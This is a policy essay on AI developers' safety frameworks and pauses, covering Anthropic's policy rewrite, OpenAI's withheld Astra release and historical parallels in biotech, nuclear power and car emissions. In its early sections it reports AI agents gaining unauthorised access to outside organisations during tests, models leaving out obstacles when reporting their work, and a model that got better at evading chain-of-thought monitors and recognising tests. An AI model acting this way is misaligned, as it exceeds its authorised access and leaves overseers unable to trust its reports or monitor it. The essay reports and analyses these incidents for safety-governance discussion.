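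Anthropic's training pause in the summer also followed incidents. Its agents had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It had also halted hacking evaluations by outside testers. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its formal commitment to pause, but it was evidently still willing to pause briefly once something had gone wrong.

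OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. A failed test stopped the release, and no new threshold was involved. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for the company's safety systems, said the model was better than earlier ones in some respects but fell short at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what work it had done.

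OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on November 17, 50 days after the company confirmed its decision. Customers waited almost seven weeks longer for an improved Astra if OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 at the start of October, or about two and a half weeks longer if it had planned to do so at the end of the month.

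It isn't clear how fully GPT-6.2 fixed the faults for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 was more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of those faults. GPT-6.2 may still be a big improvement on GPT-6.1, since the report compares it with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI rejected one model for poor reporting and then released another that had become worse in a related way, so it ought to explain how much misreporting it will accept in a released model.

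### High in self-improvement

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, which means it can contribute substantially to AI research. OpenAI went somewhat beyond the security controls its framework requires at this level. Before expanding the model's use in Codex, its programming tool, the company tested the model's behavior, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system called Control Room to monitor and stop tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

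IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that Control Room can prevent further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. That would be much faster than the two and a half hours in September, if somebody gives the order promptly. OpenAI had been working on isolation and monitoring since July because of the incidents, so much of what it needed for this threshold already existed. If it delayed wider internal use, the delay was probably short.

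Thezvi credits OpenAI for acknowledging that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, but doubts that its safeguards would be enough when it matters most. One reason is that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. He expects this monitoring to lose its value soon where it is most needed, though he accepts that monitors can still catch some sabotage attempts when they have access to both the model's reasoning and its actions. If he is right, developers can't assume that a safeguard ready for one model will be ready for the next.

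### Anthropic's holds without a threshold

No formal threshold triggered the longest hold in the table, Anthropic's hold on Mythos. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally because it was so good at finding software flaws, and in June 2026 it released a related version with tighter restrictions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a later post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Because only the release was delayed, Anthropic could still learn from the model and work on its successors.

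Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation from November 30 that the company had recently decided these models required better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; for a company three months ahead, it would be half the lead.

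Anthropic is using the time to improve both the security of its weights and the model's alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing outside software with its own. Smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time. The security measures are useful, but six weeks isn't long enough to build secure facilities or obtain new chips, so the standard Anthropic set itself must be well short of SL5. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls even the best practices Anthropic promotes "woefully inadequate".

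Anthropic also introduced a fixed wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research intended to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. It can't shorten this wait by preparing early, the way it can shorten a hold for a missing safeguard.

Tech Trenches makes the more basic objection that outsiders can't check whether the pretraining delay happened, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training begins. The blog's best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

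WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. The rise is weak evidence of how much the six-week delay cost the company, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay and, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that same day. Anthropic itself will judge the progress on safety, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

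## When developers change the rule instead of waiting

Amodei can extend Anthropic's delay in January because Anthropic sets the standard its next model must meet. A company that sets its own standard can also end a delay early, or never begin one, without building the missing safeguard.

Birch, the invented developer that reached its threshold with an 18-month safeguard still to build, has four ways to keep working. It can amend its policy so that it no longer requires the safeguard. It can invoke an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards if competitors proceed without equivalent ones. It can re-examine the test results and conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold. Or it can keep the rule and decide that a simpler protection, which takes two months, satisfies it.

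Outsiders would notice some of these more easily than others. Anyone can compare an amended policy with the old text, and an escape clause may require the company to announce when it invokes the clause. A generous reading of test results is much harder to spot because it may be one paragraph in a long technical report. A lowered standard is also hard to spot unless the original was specific enough to measure against.

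Some of these changes are small and well meant. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and in one area it hadn't designed its tests to show the policy's safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. It then extended the interval between tests to six months and added a note that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and rushing tests does make them worse. But less frequent testing and an unproven margin both give a developer less warning, and Anthropic accepted them after finding the original rule hard to follow.

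### Why preparation for ASL-4 stalled

The biggest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The old policy never spelled out its ASL-4 standards in detail. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require the company to protect its weights from state-backed thieves once a model could either substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.

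Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching capabilities like these within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then. Anthropic would have had to pause, potentially for years, or prioritize security so heavily that the effect was similar, for example by offering its models only in very limited settings. A pause of years fits SL5's likely lead time. But Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's SL4, which is less demanding, and nobody has published a lead time for SL4.

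According to Karnofsky, the goals for ASL-4 felt daunting and abstract, which helps explain the lack of urgency. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't arrive soon. The cost calculation above predicts much the same behaviour from a company that expects to drop a rule when it would take effect.

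He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models were below the higher thresholds and that its safeguards were on track. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He was arguing for the new policy at the time, so he had a reason to describe the old one as harmful, but few people volunteer that their employer's safety findings were under pressure.

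The old policy left Anthropic a lot of room for judgement. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the lower of its two research thresholds. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise, so its classification of Opus 4.6 depended heavily on those assessments.

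Whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold made little practical difference. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which covered much of what the threshold would have required. It had no such easy precaution at the thresholds that required ASL-4, where wrongly judging a model to be below the threshold would have meant skipping a pause of a year or more.

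The wording of a standard can leave just as much room for interpretation. According to Karnofsky, people disagreed about what ASL-3 security was meant to prevent. Some thought it should stop even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower requirement, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without its limits on outgoing data. The May 2025 amendment on insiders resolved the disagreement in favour of the lower requirement.

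### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause until they are ready | No commitment to pause |
| Security against states | ASL-4 standard at higher thresholds | SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections for weapons risks | Required | Required whatever competitors do |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a written safety case at the lower one | One threshold, at which Anthropic pursues its roadmap goals |
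| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Future safety work | Standards for later capability levels | A public roadmap of dated, non-binding goals |
| Reports on risk | Tied mainly to particular models and thresholds | A general report every three to six months |

Anthropic changed the starting point for future protections, but Williams and Freund stress that it didn't lower any it already had. Under the old policy, Anthropic began from a high standard and could come down if competitors didn't match it. Now it begins from a lower standard and goes up if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's protection that is more effective and costs about the same.

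The Frontier Safety Roadmap is supposed to provide the pressure that the threat of a pause once did. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate many departments around a few public goals, and says the company will try not to make a goal easier just because it can't achieve it. The penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment, which Karnofsky thinks is still a strong incentive. He also expects realistic goals to draw more effort, much as a runner goes faster when chasing a personal best than a world record.

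In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the danger from its public models, and from internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why it went ahead with them. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must both approve any report that relies partly on the argument that a model adds little to existing danger. Outside review is required only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

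thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revised policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about which models Anthropic may release. Anthropic promises a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text requires a Risk Report to be good. He expects outsiders to compare different companies' reports, so that a good report from one company puts pressure on the others, but that depends on how many people care enough to read them.

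A rule written around specific dangers can miss the first one that matters. Anthropic had never made hacking a formal category, and version 3.0 also dropped its references to hacking in the same month that the company began holding back Mythos because of its hacking ability.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April it clarified that the research threshold means a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress, not in the productivity of individual researchers. It also made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The policy reached version 3.4 on July 8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous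 report. Outsiders therefore have to check whether a threshold has changed before they can tell whether a new model is closer to it than the last one was.

### Was the old policy ever a commitment?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, doesn't think a promise to pause counts as a commitment if the company can rewrite it at any time. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's policy bound it to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. But he argues that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they didn't.

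Karnofsky replies that Anthropic couldn't rewrite its policy whenever it wanted. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took him a year of hard work. That fairly answers the charge that the policy meant nothing, but a slow revision process doesn't do much to preserve a long pause. A company facing a two-year wait for state-grade security could spend the first year revising its policy and still avoid the second year of waiting.

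Other critics said people had relied on the promise, for example when they decided where to work. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how little detail anyone gave about who had promised what. His own hopes had rested on regulation, and he had written about escape clauses from the start.

Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was consistent in their own conversations, but objects to what other Anthropic employees told him. He says that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if its rivals did the same, it could have written that plainly. The old policy did include the condition, but in a footnote. Williams and Freund partly agree with Habryka. They think Anthropic made the commitment look more binding than it was and failed to correct the impression. Anthropic seems to have had little incentive to correct it, because people admired the company for the stronger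 commitment they thought it had made.

The case for dropping the promise rests mainly on the likely effects of pausing alone. Karnofsky believes that several companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and hire people. He adds that the company in the lead can most credibly propose that everybody stop, just as a winning chess player can most credibly offer a draw. Anthropic would lose that credibility by falling behind.

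Karnofsky also expects developers to become concerned about a risk before they have evidence that would convince others. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had paused in May 2025 to raise the alarm, it would have had nothing to convince anyone with. Karnofsky thinks people would have called it deluded and listened less the next time. This is a good argument against pausing at the first sign of doubt, but a weaker one against waiting for security that would be needed whether or not anyone else was convinced.

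Some critics on LessWrong objected that Karnofsky treats the political climate as beyond Anthropic's influence, when its leaders help to shape it and could have told the public that a pause was both possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In October 2026 it set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027 to publish a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it hadn't. The following month, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called for regulators to have the power to block internal training as well as commercial releases.

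Critics also pointed to Karnofsky's financial interests. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and a long pause before the company's stock market listing could have cost its owners a lot of money. That's a reason to check his claims about lead times and rivals against other sources, though the claims about lead times, at least, are fairly well supported.

Williams and Freund reluctantly side with Anthropic. They think the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the last option because they never thought Anthropic would pause. They wish it had offered more in exchange, such as a minimum level of staffing for the roadmap goals, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

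### Escape clauses

Anthropic rewrote its policy without ever invoking its escape clause. In 2023, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version was far broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. The condition about other developers would probably have been easy to meet at the thresholds that required ASL-4, because no competitor was known to have state-grade security either.

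Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke the clause. Some people hoped that invoking it would shock governments into action, but he expected it to pass with little notice and to teach other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. In Williams and Freund's view, a company relying on the clause also has an incentive to argue that its model adds little risk even if it adds a lot.

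The other leading developers have similar provisions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser because DeepMind doesn't have to wait for a particular event or confirm anything about a rival. Where a safeguard works only if everyone adopts it, the framework recommends it to the whole industry, and DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic adopted much the same approach a year later. OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of these, but they still allow its safeguards to be weak if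 the other developer's are weaker.

### What the roadmap has produced so far

Anthropic records each change to its roadmap, and its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so outsiders can see which goals slipped. The table shows where the goals stood on October 19, 2026.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
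| List what an isolated research environment needs, with costs and timelines | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Find ways past the weapons classifiers better than outside testers can | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its written principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
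| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Strengthen security across the board | July 1, 2027 | Still open |

The clearest success is the work on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways past them and compared it with people competing for rewards. The comparison covered 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers, and the system won 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other. The system took a day or two, while the people had taken weeks to months. This is the sort of ambitious but achievable goal Karnofsky had in mind, and Anthropic met it almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, as it does for every goal on the list.

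The goal closest to state-grade security went less well. Anthropic planned a very small simulation of how its researchers would work on isolated networks with matching physical security. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months so the same people could work on general security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

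By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity researchers would lose, and had looked into which of the systems it would need to change had the longest lead times. It hadn't focused on physical security, "in favor of other work", and added data centre security to its general goals only that month. Shielded buildings are among the slowest parts of SL5 to construct, so this project has done little to shorten the longest part of the wait.

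Anthropic seems to have become less sceptical about isolation. In May it doubted that fully isolated networks were practical at all. In October it said it planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon, and by the end of November it had isolated training clusters, though these may fall well short of SL4.

The retired goal concerned the written principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Anthropic kept the public version up to date and reported tests of Claude's behaviour, but it tested its own safety arguments less than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Under the old policy, a missed safety requirement could, at least in theory, have stopped a model. Anthropic retired this goal 18 days after the target date and announced that it would think about better ones.

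### The threshold arrives

The situation Karnofsky had worried about soon arose under the new policy. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), relying on Gizmodo's reporting, says that Anthropic warned in a November 2 stock market filing that it might be nearing its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In the November 10 version of the filing, Anthropic said that people should regard the threshold as already reached. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

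This finding came eight and a half months after version 3.0 took effect. Before version 3.0, the same kind of finding would have required ASL-4 security. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic has since revised the threshold, and Playtech reports that an acceleration the company only anticipates can now count. But Karnofsky was right that the change couldn't be delayed for long.

If Anthropic had kept the old policy and started building SL4 in February 2025, when Karnofsky began arguing for the rewrite, it would have had a 21-month head start. If SL4 takes less than 21 months, there would have been no hold. If it takes as long as SL5 probably does, 22 to 45 months, the hold would have lasted 1 to 24 months, not counting activation. Nobody knows which is closer, and Anthropic had far less money in early 2025 than it has now. Still, a company that spends a year deciding whether to keep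 a rule could have used that year to build the safeguards.

Under the new policy, the finding commits Anthropic to pursuing its roadmap goals. On November 10, Anthropic's target date for monitoring all its critical AI development was more than seven weeks away, and its target date for general security improvements was nearly eight months away. A rule that made work wait until those goals were met could have stopped Anthropic for most of that time. The six-week delay to pretraining doesn't seem to have been a response to the finding, since Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement in its October 26 prospectus.

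Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said that it had reached its most important research threshold. This looks like an example of what Karnofsky predicted, that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once a finding no longer forced it to stop. It is hard to imagine Anthropic making the announcement if the result had been a pause of a year or more. It may also have done so because a company preparing to sell shares can get into legal trouble for playing down a risk. The finding achieved less than it would have under the old policy, because the public learned that the danger had arrived while the security once thought necessary for it was still missing.

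### Does OpenAI's stoppage prove Karnofsky wrong?

Karnofsky claimed that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI held back Astra on its own, at least partly because of its framework.

The delay lasted at most four weeks, which may not have been significant. If capabilities double every four months, that is less than a quarter of a doubling. A developer that didn't start on SL5 until it had warning would face a hold at least ten times as long. OpenAI also decided during the hold what the safeguards would have to be, so it never had to choose between changing its rule and waiting long enough to lose its position.

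The Astra case is evidence against the view that these frameworks never stop anything. It doesn't refute Karnofsky's claim, which was about the long holds that state-grade security would require. A counterexample to that claim would be a company that kept to its rule for a year while a rival overtook it. The closest thing to a test so far is Anthropic's decision to change its rule about ASL-4.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining is harder for Karnofsky to explain. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in releases, but Anthropic postponed the start of training, which affects development directly. Karnofsky had expected a company that paused alone to look deluded and to help its rivals attract money, yet Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them anyway. He never ruled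 out a unilateral pause in the right circumstances, and opinion had shifted considerably by November. But a leading company can recover from a six-week delay. Habryka, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, fears that the stock market listing will increase the pressure on Anthropic to protect its lead, which would make a longer pause less likely.

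## Other fields that made permission wait for a safeguard

Anthropic could drop its pause commitment because it had written the rule itself. American biologists, power companies and car makers have also had to wait for missing safeguards, but under rules that no single laboratory or company could change. The longest wait has lasted fifty years, though the car makers never had to stop.

| | Gene splicing | Nuclear power in California | Car exhaust |
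|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Federal research guidelines, 1976 | State law, 1976 | Federal law, 1970 |
| Missing safeguard | Secure laboratories, certified organisms and plasmids | Approved disposal of high-level waste | Technology to cut emissions by about 90% |
| Who could supply it | Universities and researchers, with federal certification | The federal government | Car makers and their suppliers |
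| Wait | Months for some experiments, up to two and a half years for others | 50 years so far | No halt, but deadlines slipped by five or six years |
| Did the rule hold? | Mostly, until the government relaxed it | Yes | The limits mostly did, the dates didn't |

### Gene splicing and the race for insulin

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, usually means inserting DNA from another organism into a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies. In July 1974, a committee of leading biologists worried that this might create dangerous microbes and asked colleagues to defer certain experiments. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violations of this voluntary pause. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, issued formal guidelines.

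Anyone using NIH money had to match each experiment to two kinds of containment, physical and biological. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets. For biological containment, researchers had to use bacteria that were unlikely to survive an escape, and for the riskier experiments they had to send NIH data proving this. NIH also had to certify the plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry a foreign gene into a bacterium.

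Much of the containment required for recombinant DNA research was scarce. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard worked in MIT's P3 laboratory for a year because Harvard hadn't finished its own, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978). When Time's *Doomsday* described the new rules, two new P4 facilities in the United States were still only "almost ready", one of them a trailer behind a barbed-wire fence. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) shows that by August 1977, 14 months after the guidelines came out, drug companies could get a specially weakened strain that NIH had certified.

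The best-documented wait was for approval of a plasmid called pBR322, which already existed. Its makers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) asked NIH to approve it in December 1976. An NIH committee gave provisional approval in January 1977 but wanted more safety data, which arrived in May. The director certified the plasmid on July 7, about seven months after the request. The committee met four times a year, and the NIH office that ran the system described itself as "desperately understaffed".

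Meanwhile, UCSF was racing Harvard and others to clone the insulin gene. A UCSF researcher heard by telephone that the plasmid pBR322 had been approved, didn't realise that certification was a separate step, and started using it. His group learned of the mistake on February 4, 1977, but continued until at least March 3 to work with the bacteria it had already made. By then it had the rat insulin gene. It destroyed the bacteria later that month and repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified on April 18. On May 23 it announced its success without mentioning the first attempt.

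NIH's deputy director had heard about the breach informally in March, but the office responsible for the rules didn't find out until September, from a journalist. In a later patent case, a federal district court found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines by continuing after February 4. The university had appealed by the time Cook-Deegan wrote his account.

Obeying the rule in the end delayed UCSF by less than three months, on top of the time it had already spent waiting for a better plasmid. The delay did not make the work safer, because the plasmid that NIH had certified was less safe than the forbidden one, pBR322. It also worked less well. An AI developer could face the same problem if an outside body had to certify its safeguards. It might have a better monitoring system ready but have to keep using the old one until the new one was certified.

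#### Ways around the guidelines

Cloning natural human DNA required a P4 laboratory, and only military germ-warfare laboratories qualified, according to Stern's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995). Researchers from Harvard and UCSF therefore went abroad. Gilbert's team spent a month in a British military laboratory, where they had to shower on the way in and out, he recalls in DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*. Their attempt failed because of contamination, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978). Contamination also contributed to the failure of a UCSF researcher's attempt in France.

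Genentech, a small start-up, won the race from a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. It built the insulin gene out of chemicals, and the guidelines didn't cover synthetic DNA. Chemists had improved this method during the pause in gene splicing. The first artificial gene took 24 researchers nine years, but one of Genentech's partners had since cut the time to weeks. Genentech had other advantages, including a single goal and no students to train, so the rules weren't the only reason it won. But the rules delayed its rivals and didn't apply to Genentech because its gene was synthetic, which was unrelated to what the finished bacteria could do.

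Most frontier safety frameworks avoid this gap because they tie safeguards to what a model can do, however the developer built it. But someone then has to measure what the model can do, which is much harder than checking where a piece of DNA came from.

#### Why most laboratories obeyed

Cook-Deegan considers the guidelines a remarkable success and counts only two known violations. Scientists took the danger seriously at first. Later they understood that a breach could lose them public trust while Congress was considering 16 bills on the subject, and NIH's director presented the guidelines as the milder alternative to legislation. NIH also controlled the funding. It suspended one Harvard scientist's recombinant DNA grants for five months over missing paperwork, although investigators concluded that he had worked safely throughout. No national law bound private companies, but Johnson (1982)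 reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most chose to comply.

NIH also relaxed the rules before they became intolerable. In June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA couldn't make it cause disease. Eighteen months later, NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It then revised the guidelines roughly every three months. Many researchers could therefore proceed because NIH no longer required the safeguard, whether or not anyone had finished building it. Cook-Deegan thinks more of them would have broken the rules if NIH had been less flexible.

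NIH and Anthropic both relaxed their rules, but for different reasons. NIH had evidence that the danger was smaller than people had feared. When Anthropic revised its policy, it mainly argued that pausing alone would do little good, and incidents the following summer made AI look more dangerous.

NIH also had a funder's power over laboratories, which nobody has over AI developers because they raise their own money. It could also take its time, whereas a seven-month certification would last nearly two doublings if AI capabilities double every four months. NIH's director spent a third to a half of his working hours on the controversy between 1976 and 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, yet the revision still took a year and a half. But an AI regulator would supervise only a handful of frontier developers,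 while gene splicing eventually spread to thousands of laboratories.

### Nuclear power in California

A 1976 California law makes permission for new reactors depend on a safeguard that their owners can't build. The text reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* bars new nuclear plants from receiving land-use permission or state certification until the California Energy Commission finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The federal government must have approved the method, and the commission must report its finding to the state legislature. The law exempted the reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

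A power company could pay for research into nuclear waste disposal, but it couldn't approve its own method. Permanent disposal is also the federal government's job, and the government needs a site, money from Congress and some political acceptance of the place it chooses. The company therefore can't shorten the wait by starting early. The federal government could end the wait, but it loses very little when a Californian company can't build a reactor. Because the losses fall on people who don't control the lead time, even enormous losses give those who do control it little reason to hurry.

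A related section on reprocessing used fuel, in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*, lets agencies grant a project's other permits before the project meets the requirement, as long as construction doesn't start. A company could use such a provision to shorten its activation time, but few will pay to have everything else ready when nobody can say whether the wait will last five years or fifty.

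The utility PG&E had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast, according to Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), and it fought California's law up to the Supreme Court. It argued that federal law did not allow a state ban because the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants. The Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that California had acted for economic reasons, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down and leave customers with the cost.

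The law remained in force in 2026. Sierra Club, which supports it, counts half a dozen failed attempts in twenty years to get around it. The latest was AB 2647, a bill that a state assembly committee blocked in April. American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* explains that the bill would have exempted "advanced" reactors, meaning designs with better safety and less waste that federal regulators had licensed since 2005. Companies could have built these reactors without a solution to the disposal problem. Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) argues for repealing the ban. A campaign group quoted in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* says the country is no closer to a responsible solution for the waste than it was in 1976.

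The law may have stopped fewer reactors than its fifty years suggest. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close Diablo Canyon for an environmental group, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no Californian power company has had "the slightest interest" in building more, given the cost. Cavanagh isn't a neutral observer, but if he is right, the law made little difference for much of that time because the companies wouldn't have built reactors anyway. That would also have made the law easy to keep.

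Some safeguards for advanced AI, such as the chips SL5 requires and the research behind a strong safety case, are also largely outside a developer's control. Like California, a developer that promises to wait for them can't shorten the wait much by spending money.

An AI developer is unlikely to keep a promise to wait for a safeguard for as long as California has kept its rule on new reactors. Californians could get electricity from other sources, and no rival could take a waiting company's customers by building a reactor elsewhere in the state. An AI developer's customers can switch to a better model within days. The rule also survived because its opponents had to win a vote in the legislature, where it had organised defenders, whereas a company can amend its own policy.

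### Why the car deadlines kept slipping

Car makers, unlike nuclear companies, could develop the missing safeguard themselves, but they did so only when they believed the government would punish them if they didn't.

California's first exhaust rules required control devices only once suitable ones existed. This gave car makers little reason to invent any, so the state turned to outside suppliers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Time for a U-Turn* (2017), which is highly critical of the industry, accuses car makers of collusion and of "slow walking progress" in this period. Independent companies developed four devices, but the car makers, who had claimed that they needed more time, used none of them and quickly brought out their own. Many of the independent developers then left the field because they no longer trusted the state's process to reward their investment.

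MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* recounts that Congress lost patience with the lack of progress and in 1970 wrote limits, deadlines and penalties into the Clean Air Act. Car makers had to cut emissions by 90%, starting with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975 models and then nitrogen oxides in 1976 models. They could use any method they liked, but the technology to meet the standards didn't exist when Congress passed the act, according to Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016).

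The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extended the deadlines by one year in 1973 and again in 1975. Congress also postponed them in 1974 and 1977, and in 1977 it loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides. The limits took effect for 1980 and 1981 models.

The approach was much better at producing technology than at meeting its deadlines. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits it with bringing in catalytic converters, exhaust devices that turn pollutants into less harmful gases. The first type, which dealt with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, arrived in 1975, the year of the original deadline. A second type that also handled nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. Car makers also depended on the fuel industry, because lead in petrol ruins a converter. From 1974, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes, the EPA required new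 cars with converters to run on unleaded petrol.

#### The trouble with threatening a whole industry

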